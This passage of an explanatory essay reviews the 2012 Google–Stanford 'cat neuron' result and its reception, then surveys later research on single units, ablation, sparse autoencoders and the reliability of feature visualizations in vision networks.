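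The blog post *google brain* (29 June 2012) made this objection directly. It accepted that the network contained prototypes of cats, faces and bodies, but said the network "has no concept of what the images represent". That seems right if "concept" has its ordinary sense. The post also said that the network did not learn to recognize cats at all, which goes too far unless recognizing requires more than telling cats from other things better than chance.

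Dean's next sentence in the Times also weakens the claim: "We probably have other ones that are side views of cats." If so, the cat neuron detects cats' faces from roughly the front, and nothing in the published work connects it to the neurons for side views. A concept of cats would have to cover both views. Le and colleagues could have looked for a neuron, or a small group of neurons, that responds to the same cat from the front and the side but not to dogs. They published no results for cats in profile or for dogs as a separate category.

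Dean also told Slate (*In Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough, Google Computers Teach Themselves To Spot Cats*, 2012) that the network had learned many features that mean little to people, such as "tool-like objects oriented at 30 degrees", which included spatulas and needle-nose pliers. People have no word for that category, but long, thin objects at the same angle form similar patterns of pixels. A cat's face is a distinctive pattern too. The simplest explanation is that the network learned both features in the same way, from appearance alone, and that only one of them matches a word. The Halle Berry cell of 2005, by contrast, responded to the actress's written name as well as to pictures of her.

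### Grandmother neurons and newborn brains

Markoff wrote that the network "appeared to closely mirror" biological theories in which single brain cells learn to detect important objects. The paper addresses the narrower question of whether the specificity of a grandmother neuron could be learned from unlabeled data. That concerns how such cells might arise if they exist. The experiment shows that such learning is partly possible, for broad categories like faces. It can't show that the brain contains such cells, because an artificial network could learn a face neuron whether or not the brain has them.

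The 2012 neurons were also not selective enough to be good models of grandmother neurons, and the group searched only for single neurons. A network that represents faces by a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons will still have one neuron that detects faces better than the others, so finding that neuron doesn't show that the network relies on it. Later researchers tested whether networks rely on single units by switching them off.

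The claim about babies is just as cautious in the paper, which calls such learning "at least in principle possible". This is sound as an argument about possibility, because a system learned a rough face detector without labels or rewards, so neither is strictly necessary.

Ng had other reasons to find the idea plausible. He has recalled a calculation that Hinton once sketched for him on a napkin. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections, and 30 years last about 10⁹ seconds. If each connection has to learn just one bit, the brain must take in

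10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 10⁵ bits per second

No parent supplies labels at anywhere near that rate, so nearly all of the information would have to come from unlabeled sights and sounds. Ng himself calls the argument crude. It depends on every connection storing a separate bit from experience, but genes may set up much of the wiring and many connections may be redundant. Even if the conclusion about where the information comes from is right, it is no reason to think that a brain, or a computer, should learn by reconstructing its input with few active units.

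The paper doesn't compare the network with real infants. The network received unrelated still frames, mostly filmed by adults who had chosen what to point the camera at, while a baby sees a continuous, moving scene with the same few people in it. This is a bigger difference than the number of images, since a baby that takes one glance per second for 12 hours a day gets through 10 million glances in about 230 days. On Hacker News, one commenter wondered how well a person would do after seeing nothing but 10 million small still images in complete silence. When someone answered that babies outperform any vision program with less data, another commenter doubted it, because babies get much richer input and movement is crucial for making sense of an image.

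Babies probably don't start from the equivalent of random weights either. Psychologists have found that newborns turn towards face-like patterns within hours of birth. Babies also get plenty of rewards from the people whose faces they are learning. The 2012 result suggests that a learner could learn to detect faces without these advantages, but it doesn't show that babies learn that way.

### The case for computing power

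A Google employee made the best contemporary argument for the enthusiasts in *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post on the blog Educating Silicon in the week of the conference. The employee considered the paper more important in the long term than Google's self-driving cars.

The author argued that support vector machines and boosting (a way of combining many weak classifiers) had dominated machine learning for the previous twenty years. If computers had suddenly become a million times faster during that time, it would not have been clear how to use the extra speed. The 2012 network seemed to change that, because a much larger version of familiar methods gave much better results. The author concluded that "raw computation is now the key limiting factor for machine learning" and that researchers had a meaningful chance of matching the learning abilities of animals.

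The post gives three pieces of evidence. A feature for whole faces had emerged only because it helped the network describe its input compactly, whereas earlier work had produced edges and corners. The feature tolerated changes of scale and rotations in depth, though nobody had designed it to. The network had also beaten the ImageNet record by 70%.

According to the post, even a data center from 2050 would not immediately solve machine learning, because training these networks still involved "black magic" and researchers chose the number and width of layers more or less arbitrarily. Some models that came close to the record on MNIST failed to learn at all if the colors of the digits were inverted. The ImageNet network was still wrong about 85% of the time.

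The ImageNet result supports this argument better than it supports Google's own account. Dean and Ng wrote that they achieved the 70% improvement by using vast amounts of unlabeled data. But about two thirds of the gain remained when the group trained the same network without unsupervised pretraining. The network's size may explain that part, although the architecture was also different.

Other accounts made the role of labels even less clear. In November, Markoff (2012) wrote in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs* that Dean and Ng had programmed the computers to train themselves to recognize 20,000 kinds of object, but he didn't mention that the pictures came with labels. One Hacker News commenter thought the network had found the 20,000 categories by itself in YouTube videos, but people had defined all of them for ImageNet.

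The paper does not show how performance grows with the size of the network. One skeptic on Hacker News wrote that gains from more data and computing usually tail off quickly, and that the same kind of extrapolation would have predicted that naive Bayes, a very simple classifier, would solve AI. Ng and Le had seen some evidence to the contrary. In an undated interview, *Andrew Ng with Quoc Le*, they recall that Adam Coates at Stanford had early success with scaling up neural networks. Le says that in his own experiments, too, only more data and more computing had made a big difference. Yet in the 2013 replication, whose first author was Coates, the best units of the largest network were less selective than those of the smaller one, though a larger network can perform better overall without having better cat neurons.

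David Bader, a specialist in high-performance computing at Georgia Tech, told Markoff that computers might be able to model the whole visual cortex by 2020. That didn't happen, and closing the millionfold gap in size would have taken about 20 doublings in seven and a half years, or one every four and a half months.

### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was the best-known critic of deep learning in this period. His essays addressed more than the cat paper, though people sometimes read them as replies to it. *Is “Deep Learning” a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (Marcus, 2012), published in The New Yorker in November, responded in part to Markoff's article of that month. Markoff's article covered drug discovery, traffic signs and speech translation, and the Google network was one example among several.

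Marcus argued that deep learning was only part of what an intelligent machine needs. He said deep learning had no way to represent causal relationships, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms, and no obvious way to perform logical inferences. He thought it would probably struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling" or "identical to", and that it was far from integrating knowledge about what objects are, what they are for and how people use them.

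Marcus's criticism fits the 2012 network well. A neuron that responds to cat faces contains no information about what cats are or do, so his list identifies what the network lacked for a concept of a cat. Marcus doesn't dispute that the neuron exists, and nothing on his list counts against that finding.

The essay has held up less well as a forecast about neural networks in general. Large language models, which are also deep networks, now carry out long chains of inference, write mathematical proofs and answer questions about what objects are for. They needed different architectures, a different training objective and far more data than the cat network had. In a 2018 article, *Deep Learning*, Marcus wrote that the field "may well be approaching a wall", as he had anticipated in 2012, but no wall appeared. His praise was more accurate. Later in 2018, he wrote in Nautilus that deep learning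 was "a terrific tool" for perceptual classification, although not a panacea.

Marcus's second New Yorker essay, *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (Marcus, 2014), attacked the press more than the research. Published on 1 January, it replied to a front-page Times story about brain-like computer chips, again by Markoff, and didn't mention the cat network. Marcus found nothing new in computers that learn from their mistakes. He traced the idea to the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built in 1957 and that the Times had also greeted as a revolution.

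The essay quotes a warning by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who had just become head of Facebook's AI laboratory. LeCun wrote that AI had "'died' about four times in five decades because of hype", as researchers made wild claims to impress investors or funding agencies and then could not deliver. He was not attacking deep learning, whose techniques he had called the hottest thing in speech recognition in Markoff's June 2012 article. He also advised readers to ignore any start-up that claims "90% accuracy" on some random task, and to be even more suspicious if it says its software works like the brain. He was not writing about Google, but the advice suits the 2012 coverage. Slate, for example, reported 82% accuracy on faces without giving the accuracy of always answering "no".

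### AlexNet and the decline of pretraining

The case for learning from unlabeled images weakened within months. In the autumn of 2012, AlexNet, a network trained only on labeled images, won the annual ImageNet competition. Its top five guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet was about a seventeenth the size of the Google–Stanford network, and Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it in under a week on two graphics processors.

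Until then, most computer vision researchers had expected hand-designed features to stay ahead of neural networks, and the benchmark results of unsupervised methods had done little to change their minds. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits AlexNet with starting the deep learning boom and says it could not have succeeded without the labeled ImageNet collection and Nvidia's CUDA software, which let programmers use graphics processors for other kinds of computation. So the Google employee was half right in June, because the field had needed more labeled data as well as more computing power.

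Krizhevsky and colleagues left pretraining out of AlexNet to keep their experiments simple, but still expected it to help. It later fell out of use for labeled image tasks because deep networks became easier to train without it. Deep networks of sigmoid units had been hard to train partly because the slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25. A gradient that passes down through seven such layers shrinks to at most 0.25⁷, or about 0.00006, of its original size unless large weights make up for it. AlexNet's units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so an active unit has a slope of 1 and the gradient passes through it without shrinking. With better starting weights and a million labels, researchers no longer needed to build a network layer by layer from unlabeled data.

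In the interview with Le, Ng said that almost all of them had probably "overestimated the short term impact of unsupervised learning" and had not realized that most of the early progress would come from labeled data. He added that learning without labels had since taken off in language. Language models learn by predicting missing or upcoming words, and the right answers come from the text.

### Learning from images without labels again

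Vision researchers later returned to unlabeled images with a similar idea, now usually called self-supervised learning, in which a network solves a puzzle whose answer comes from the image itself. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) took a patch of a photograph and one of its eight neighbors, and trained a convolutional network to predict the second patch's position relative to the first. Random guessing is right one time in eight. A network that has learned how cats' faces are arranged can do much better if one patch shows a cat's eye and the other shows the tip of an ear.

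The patch puzzle addresses a weakness of the autoencoder. Most of the error in reconstructing an image comes from textures, backgrounds and exact brightness, and knowing that the image shows a cat reduces that error only a little. In the patch puzzle, knowing the object is often enough to find the answer. The puzzle also has shortcuts, such as following a line from one patch into the next, so Doersch and colleagues left gaps between the patches and shifted them at random.

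The trained network was used to find groups of similar objects in an unlabeled photo collection, including groups of cats, people and birds. It also clearly beat random weights as a starting point for an object detector. This comparison was better evidence for learning without labels than a single selected neuron, because it measured how useful the whole representation was.

Later methods closed most of the gap with supervised training. SimCLR, which a Google team including Hinton published in 2020, trains a network to produce similar codes for two altered crops of the same picture and different codes for different pictures. A simple classifier using these codes chose the correct category from ImageNet's 1,000 for 76.5% of pictures. This matched a standard supervised network, although SimCLR needed a much wider network. The classifier still learned from labels, as the ImageNet classifiers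 of 2012 had.

Meta's DINOv3, from August 2025, is a self-supervised model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 billion images. It outperformed leading models trained on captioned pictures at tasks that need an answer for every pixel, such as outlining objects, and came close to them at classifying whole images. Its developers selected most of the training images from a pool of about 17 billion, partly by searching for ones similar to those in established datasets, and added ImageNet's photographs. The 2012 network, by contrast, had learned its cat face from unsorted YouTube frames.

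## Later experiments on single units and synthesized images

The 2009 and 2012 studies rested on the assumptions that a single unit is the right thing to describe and that the image that excites it most shows what it does. Researchers have since tested both assumptions, mostly in convolutional networks trained on labeled photographs. Those results apply to the Montreal deep belief networks and the Google–Stanford autoencoder only by analogy.

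### Random directions in a layer

The response of a layer with n units to an image x is a list of n numbers, φ(x), or a point in n-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis of that space. Instead of reading off a single unit, a researcher can choose any other direction v and compute a weighted sum of all the units:

v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, including Dumitru Erhan, the first author of the Montreal report, tested whether single units are more meaningful than random combinations of units in the same layer. For both, they found the images that produced the strongest activation, using only images the network had not seen in training, and looked at what those images had in common. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the top digits for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and the top digits for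 one random combination shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results on photographs. They concluded that random combinations are as meaningful as single units, and that the information lies in the layer as a whole.

They judged this by eye, from a few rows of pictures, and top images are a weak test. Suppose unit A outputs 1 for cats and 0 for everything else, and unit B does the same for dogs. The direction 0.8A + 0.6B gives cats 0.8, dogs 0.6 and everything else 0. Its top ten images are all cats, so it looks just as specific to cats as unit A. But the gap between cats and dogs is only 0.2, compared with 1 for unit A. If responses vary somewhat from image to image, dogs will soon appear below the top ten.

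Szegedy and colleagues report no test of random directions in the 2012 network, which they called QuocNet and used only in a separate experiment on small changes to images. The result might well have been different for that network, because its training favors some axes over others. Rotating its top layer would spread a response concentrated in one pool over many, which would raise the sparsity penalty. A direct test would be to search 125,000 random directions in the top layer for the best face detector and compare its accuracy with the best neuron's 81.7%.

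### Rotating the layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgment by eye with a count. They used a large collection of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, the program works as follows:

1. Set a threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all positions in all the images.
2. Mark the regions where the unit exceeds it.
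3. For each concept, divide the area where these regions overlap with the concept by the total area that the two cover together.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio is above 0.04.

The group applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, such as kitchens and coasts. Then they rotated the layer's axes at random and counted the matched concepts again. A rotation loses no information, and if the next layer reverses it, the network classifies every image exactly as before. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts, whereas it should have matched about as many if meaningful directions were everywhere, as Szegedy and colleagues had suggested. Smaller rotations reduced the count less. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, reports a significant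 loss in both networks tested.

This is better evidence than rows of top images, because it uses fixed labels and counts every region above the threshold. The cutoff is lenient, though. If a unit's regions and a concept's regions are equally large, the unit counts as a detector when they share only about 8% of their area. The group reports that other cutoffs changed the counts but not how the networks ranked.

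Bau and colleagues also examined ten versions of AlexNet trained on tasks without human labels, including the patch-position puzzle of Doersch and colleagues. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The group attributes this to units learning to represent whatever the task requires. For example, a network trained to color grey photographs received no color in its input and had almost no color detectors. The 2012 network learned from a different task, but the comparison suggests that its face and cat neurons may not be typical of networks trained without labels.

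A network can develop units that match an object without being given labels for that object. For example, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports units that matched trees in networks trained to classify or generate scenes.

### One unit, several scores

Whether a unit counts as an object detector also depends on the measure. Take an invented test set of 100 butterflies and 900 other pictures, and a unit with only three levels of activation:

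| Activation | Butterflies | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | 90 |
| 0 | 40 | 810 |

Its average activation is 3.0 for butterflies and 0.4 for the rest. Five measures of its selectivity give very different impressions:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision among the 10 most active images | 10/10 | 1.00 |
| Class selectivity (difference of the averages over their sum) | (3.0 − 0.4)/(3.0 + 0.4) | 0.76 |
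| Informedness (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) at the best threshold | 60/100 − 90/900 | 0.50 |
| Share of butterflies that rank above every other picture | 10/100 | 0.10 |
| Best accuracy, as in the 2012 paper | (10 + 900)/1,000 | 91% |

This is a perfect butterfly detector by the first measure, but by the last it is right 91% of the time, one percentage point more than always answering "no".

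Gale and colleagues compared measures like these on about 5,200 units in AlexNet, using the 721,536 photographs the network classified correctly. Their main example is a unit that seems to detect Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. Its class selectivity was 0.92. But those 59 images were 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the set, and 72 Monarchs did not activate the unit at all.

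The unit separates Monarchs from most other pictures rather well, with a best informedness of 0.82. At the threshold that gives this value, over 99% of the images above it showed something other than a Monarch, but much of this comes from how rare Monarchs are, as with faces in video frames. Monarchs make up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs, so a false-alarm rate of just 5% would produce about 36,000 false alarms.

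Gale and colleagues concluded that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, though they acknowledged that this is partly a question of terminology. Their firmer finding is that no unit came close to being a grandmother neuron, which would rank every image of its class above all other images. The best unit ranked 8% of its class above all other images.

Class selectivity gave higher scores than the other measures. In the second fully connected layer, two thirds of the tested units scored above 0.9 on it, while only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Class selectivity inflates the scores of units that are nearly always off. For example, a unit with an average activation of only 0.2 for one class and 0.01 for everything else scores 0.90.

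### Removing a unit

A unit can respond to an object even if the network doesn't rely on that unit. To check, researchers remove the unit, for example by setting its weights and bias to 0, and test the network again.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's class selectivity was a poor predictor of how much removing it hurt the network's performance. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective units did slightly less damage than removing others. This relationship came almost entirely from the early layers and was absent in later ones. They suggested that selectivity might even be harmful.

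Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a single unit can greatly reduce a network's accuracy on particular classes while barely changing its overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit for waterfalls cut the accuracy for waterfalls by 50%. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

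With 365 classes and 200 test images for each, the worst-hit class would show some drop in accuracy by chance. The group therefore also removed random directions, and the worst drops were smaller than those from removing single units. This result supports Bau and colleagues against Szegedy and colleagues, and it is evidence about what the network uses, not just what its units respond to.

Still, a class normally depends on several units. When Zhou and colleagues removed the five most important units for a class, its accuracy fell by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets of the same size made almost no difference. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, made units less specialized and spread the information about each class more evenly across the layer.

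*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out a further limit of removal experiments. They show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to learn them. Other units may also duplicate the missing one, so a small drop in performance doesn't prove that the unit was useless. Leavitt and Morcos got around both problems by adding a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need class selectivity, and that in some cases learning it made them worse. This is compatible with the bed unit result, because a network trained in the ordinary way can depend on selective units even if another network could do the same job without them.

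No such experiment exists for the face and cat neurons. They were in the top layer, so nothing in the YouTube-trained network used their output. A researcher could have trained a classifier on the whole layer and measured how much worse it recognized cats without the cat neuron.

### Combinations of units in self-supervised models

If a network uses combinations of units, it may have more meaningful directions than units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tests ways of finding such directions and describes the superposition hypothesis, under which a layer contains several interpretable directions that are not at right angles to one another. For instance, two units can carry three features if the features' directions are 120° apart and only one feature is usually present. Each unit then takes part in at least two features, so describing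 a unit on its own would be misleading even though the features themselves are clear.

Researchers now look for these directions with sparse autoencoders. These work on the same principle as the 2012 network, but instead of video frames they reconstruct the activations of another network that has already finished training. If a is the list of activations, the autoencoder looks for features with directions d₁, d₂, … and strengths z₁, z₂, … such that

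a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

with nearly all the strengths at 0 for any one image. Each feature is thus a combination of the original units.

The most relevant result for the cat neuron comes from *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025). It covers DINOv2, the predecessor of Meta's DINOv3 and likewise trained on images without labels. The paper scores each unit and each sparse feature for how well it captures a broad category, on a measure called ontological coverage. The counts for all layers together were:

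| | Total | Score above 0.75 | Score above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

The difference isn't due to there being eight times as many features as units, because about 60 units would have reached 0.99 if they had done so at the same rate as features. By this measure, DINOv2 represents broad categories in combinations of units rather than in single units.

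Only about one feature in a thousand scored this high, so displaying the best ones is much the same kind of selection as Le and colleagues made when they chose the best neuron. The result doesn't contradict theirs, because the 2012 test required only an imperfect separation of cat faces from other pictures, and the sparsity penalty may have made that network's single neurons more informative.

Other studies of the same family of models support this general picture but don't settle how reliable the features are. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with 200 features, on DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes. All four gave images of different classes clearly different codes, though this result concerns whole codes rather than individual features. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) compared features from DINOv2 and DINOv3, and found that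 those from ordinary activations carried over less well than those from an alternative description of what each layer computes. So even if combinations are the right place to look, the ones researchers find depend on their method. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examine how interpretable such features are.

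### Gradient ascent on networks trained with labels

The second assumption, that the most exciting image shows what a unit does, became more important as activation maximization spread. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used gradient ascent to generate an image representative of each class in a supervised network. Yosinski and colleagues (2015) applied it to hidden units as well. Instead of fixing the norm, such methods usually subtract a penalty:

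x* = arg max [h(x) − R(x)]

Here h is the unit's activation, and R is a penalty that is large for images that don't look like photographs. Researchers call R a regularizer or an image prior.

Plain gradient ascent on these networks mostly produces noise. Szegedy and colleagues had found a likely reason in another experiment. They could make every network they studied misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. For the 2012 network, they trained a car classifier on its top layer, and tiny changes to photographs of cars were enough to stop the classifier from recognizing them. Gradient ascent tends to find changes of this kind because they raise the activation while barely altering the image.

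*Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes several of the priors that discourage such noise. Yosinski and colleagues blurred the image during the search and set pixels to 0 if they had small values or little effect. Engineers at Google shifted the image randomly between steps, which gave sharper results. Another common prior penalizes differences between neighboring pixels in a way that removes speckle but preserves edges.

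A prior also influences what the researcher sees. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that the prior is already an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the picture. If the prior favors smooth, centered objects, finding one in the picture is weaker evidence about the unit. The Montreal and Google–Stanford groups fixed only the norm, so their blurry pictures depend less on what researchers expected a picture to look like. It isn't clear why their searches produced recognizable patterns without a stronger prior. One possibility is that filters trained to reconstruct images contain few patterns that the images lack, whereas a classifier can use any pattern that helps it tell the classes apart.

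Even a strong prior doesn't make most hidden units easy to name. Gale and colleagues used the Plug & Play method, which searches with the help of an image generator, to make 100 pictures for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet. Five or six people looked at each unit's pictures and said whether they had an object, animal or place in common:

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" |
|---|---|---|
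| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% |

When people agreed on the object in a hidden unit's synthesized image, that object often did not match the images that activated the unit most. The two matched 34% of the time in the convolutional layer, 23% in the fully connected layer and 95% in the output layer. The recognizable face and cat pictures of 2012 came from selected neurons, and a random neuron from the same layer might have produced a picture that nobody could recognize.

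### Units with several preferred images

A unit that responds to different kinds of image needs more than one picture. In a network trained on ImageNet, the output unit for "grocery store" has to respond to a storefront and to rows of fruit. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed a method to show each kind separately. For an output unit it works like this:

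1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record how a high layer of the network responds to each.
2. Reduce these responses to two dimensions, so that similar images lie close together, and sort them into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 images nearest to the center of each cluster.
4. Run activation maximization ten times, starting from each of these averages instead of from noise.

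The searches produced clearly different images. For "bell pepper", they produced single red peppers, groups of yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. For "movie theater", some showed the rows of seats inside and others the façade at night. When a search started from noise, nothing steered it toward one kind of image, and the result was often a mixture of fragments.

This confirms that the Montreal group's nine similar starting points could have missed other peaks. However, training with labels had made these output units respond to everything in a class, so some variety was inevitable.

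For hidden units, which are not assigned a class in training, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the 1,000 validation images that most activated each unit. Units in the first two layers showed no noticeable variety, but from the third layer on, variety increased with depth. One unit in a fully connected layer responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, and the group suggested it might represent "something underwater". They could not tell whether the unit represents that idea or only helps recognize several classes.

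The starting image also affects the result by supplying the colors and rough layout, but it doesn't determine everything. For some hidden units, searches that began from a photocopier and from a truck both ended in a yellow dog. Le and colleagues could have used much the same procedure on the cat neuron, starting from clusters of its top cat photographs, to see whether it also had a preferred image for cats in profile.

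### Whether the pictures help people predict

If a synthesized image explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the unit responds to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on Inception V1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They treated each feature map, which contains all the units that share a filter, as a single unit.

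In each trial, participants saw nine reference images that activated the unit strongly and nine that activated it very little. The references were either synthesized images or natural photographs from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly, so chance accuracy was 50%.

In the first experiment, the ten participants were right in 82% of trials with synthesized references and 92% with natural ones, which the group had intended only as a baseline. They were also faster and more confident with the natural images. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, at 72% against 91%. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, the scores were about 64% and 73%. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than others, and units that researchers had picked as especially interpretable were not significantly easier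 than random ones.

The comparison favors natural images to some extent, because the new photographs were also natural images from the same collection. Borowski and colleagues accept this but reply that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural images. They also made the task as easy as they could, using one photograph from each extreme of the unit's responses. Scores for less extreme photographs would probably be lower.

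A better argument for synthesized images was that they might isolate the feature that drives a unit, such as a dog's eye, which natural photographs rarely show on its own. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task to test this. They made two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one version, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more.

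The study had 323 online participants and two experts, who were its first authors. Each online participant saw only one type of reference image, or none, and answered 18 main trials. The main scores from the two studies were:

| Reference images | Pick the activating photograph (10 people) | Same task, second experiment (23 people) | Pick the less harmful square (online participants) |
|---|---|---|---|
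| None | near 50% | not tested | 60% |
| Synthesized | 82% | 72% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 91% | 66–67% |

Synthesized images helped, but no more than natural ones, and a mixture of the two was no better. Experts scored only 1 to 6% higher than the online participants. Always choosing the photograph in which the main object was less covered, without considering the unit, was right 63% of the time. So the synthesized and natural images added little to what people could guess from the photograph alone.

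The task may underestimate what people had understood, because squares of a fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters. It also covers only one network and one way of synthesizing images, with the priors used at the time. But it tested the advantage that synthesized images were supposed to have, and the results didn't show one.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports extensive experiments with people on a range of vision models. People could not predict the behavior of units any better in larger models or in models trained on larger datasets, and changes in architecture or training did not help either. This fits the 2013 replication of the cat network, in which the larger version had less selective units.

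### How much a maximum can reveal

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a synthesized image need not reflect how a unit behaves on photographs. They added a few units to a network to distinguish photographs from synthesized images, and used them to make a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a picture of a donut under activation maximization. The network's accuracy hardly changed.

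The group's second experiment is more relevant to the networks of 2009 and 2012, because nobody had tampered with those. They fed images synthesized for Inception V1's output classes back into the unmodified network and compared each layer's responses with its responses to photographs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, responses to a synthesized cat resembled responses to cat photographs about as little as responses to photographs of other classes did. The similarity increased only in the last third. The synthesized image therefore excites the unit partly by a route that ordinary photographs don't take. Berkes and Wiskott had warned of something similar in 2006.

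The group also proved that, for the functions that neural networks can compute, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them does not guarantee a better prediction for a new image than guessing the midpoint between the two activations. For example, if the image is a single pixel, the functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰⁰ both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1. At x = 0.9, though, f is 0.9 and g is about 0.00003.

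The proof concerns worst-case guarantees. Trained units may be much better behaved than the worst function with the same maximum, and people did score well above chance with synthesized images. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend the method for exploring a network rather than for confirming a claim, and always together with other evidence such as natural images, which Le and colleagues had also shown in 2012.
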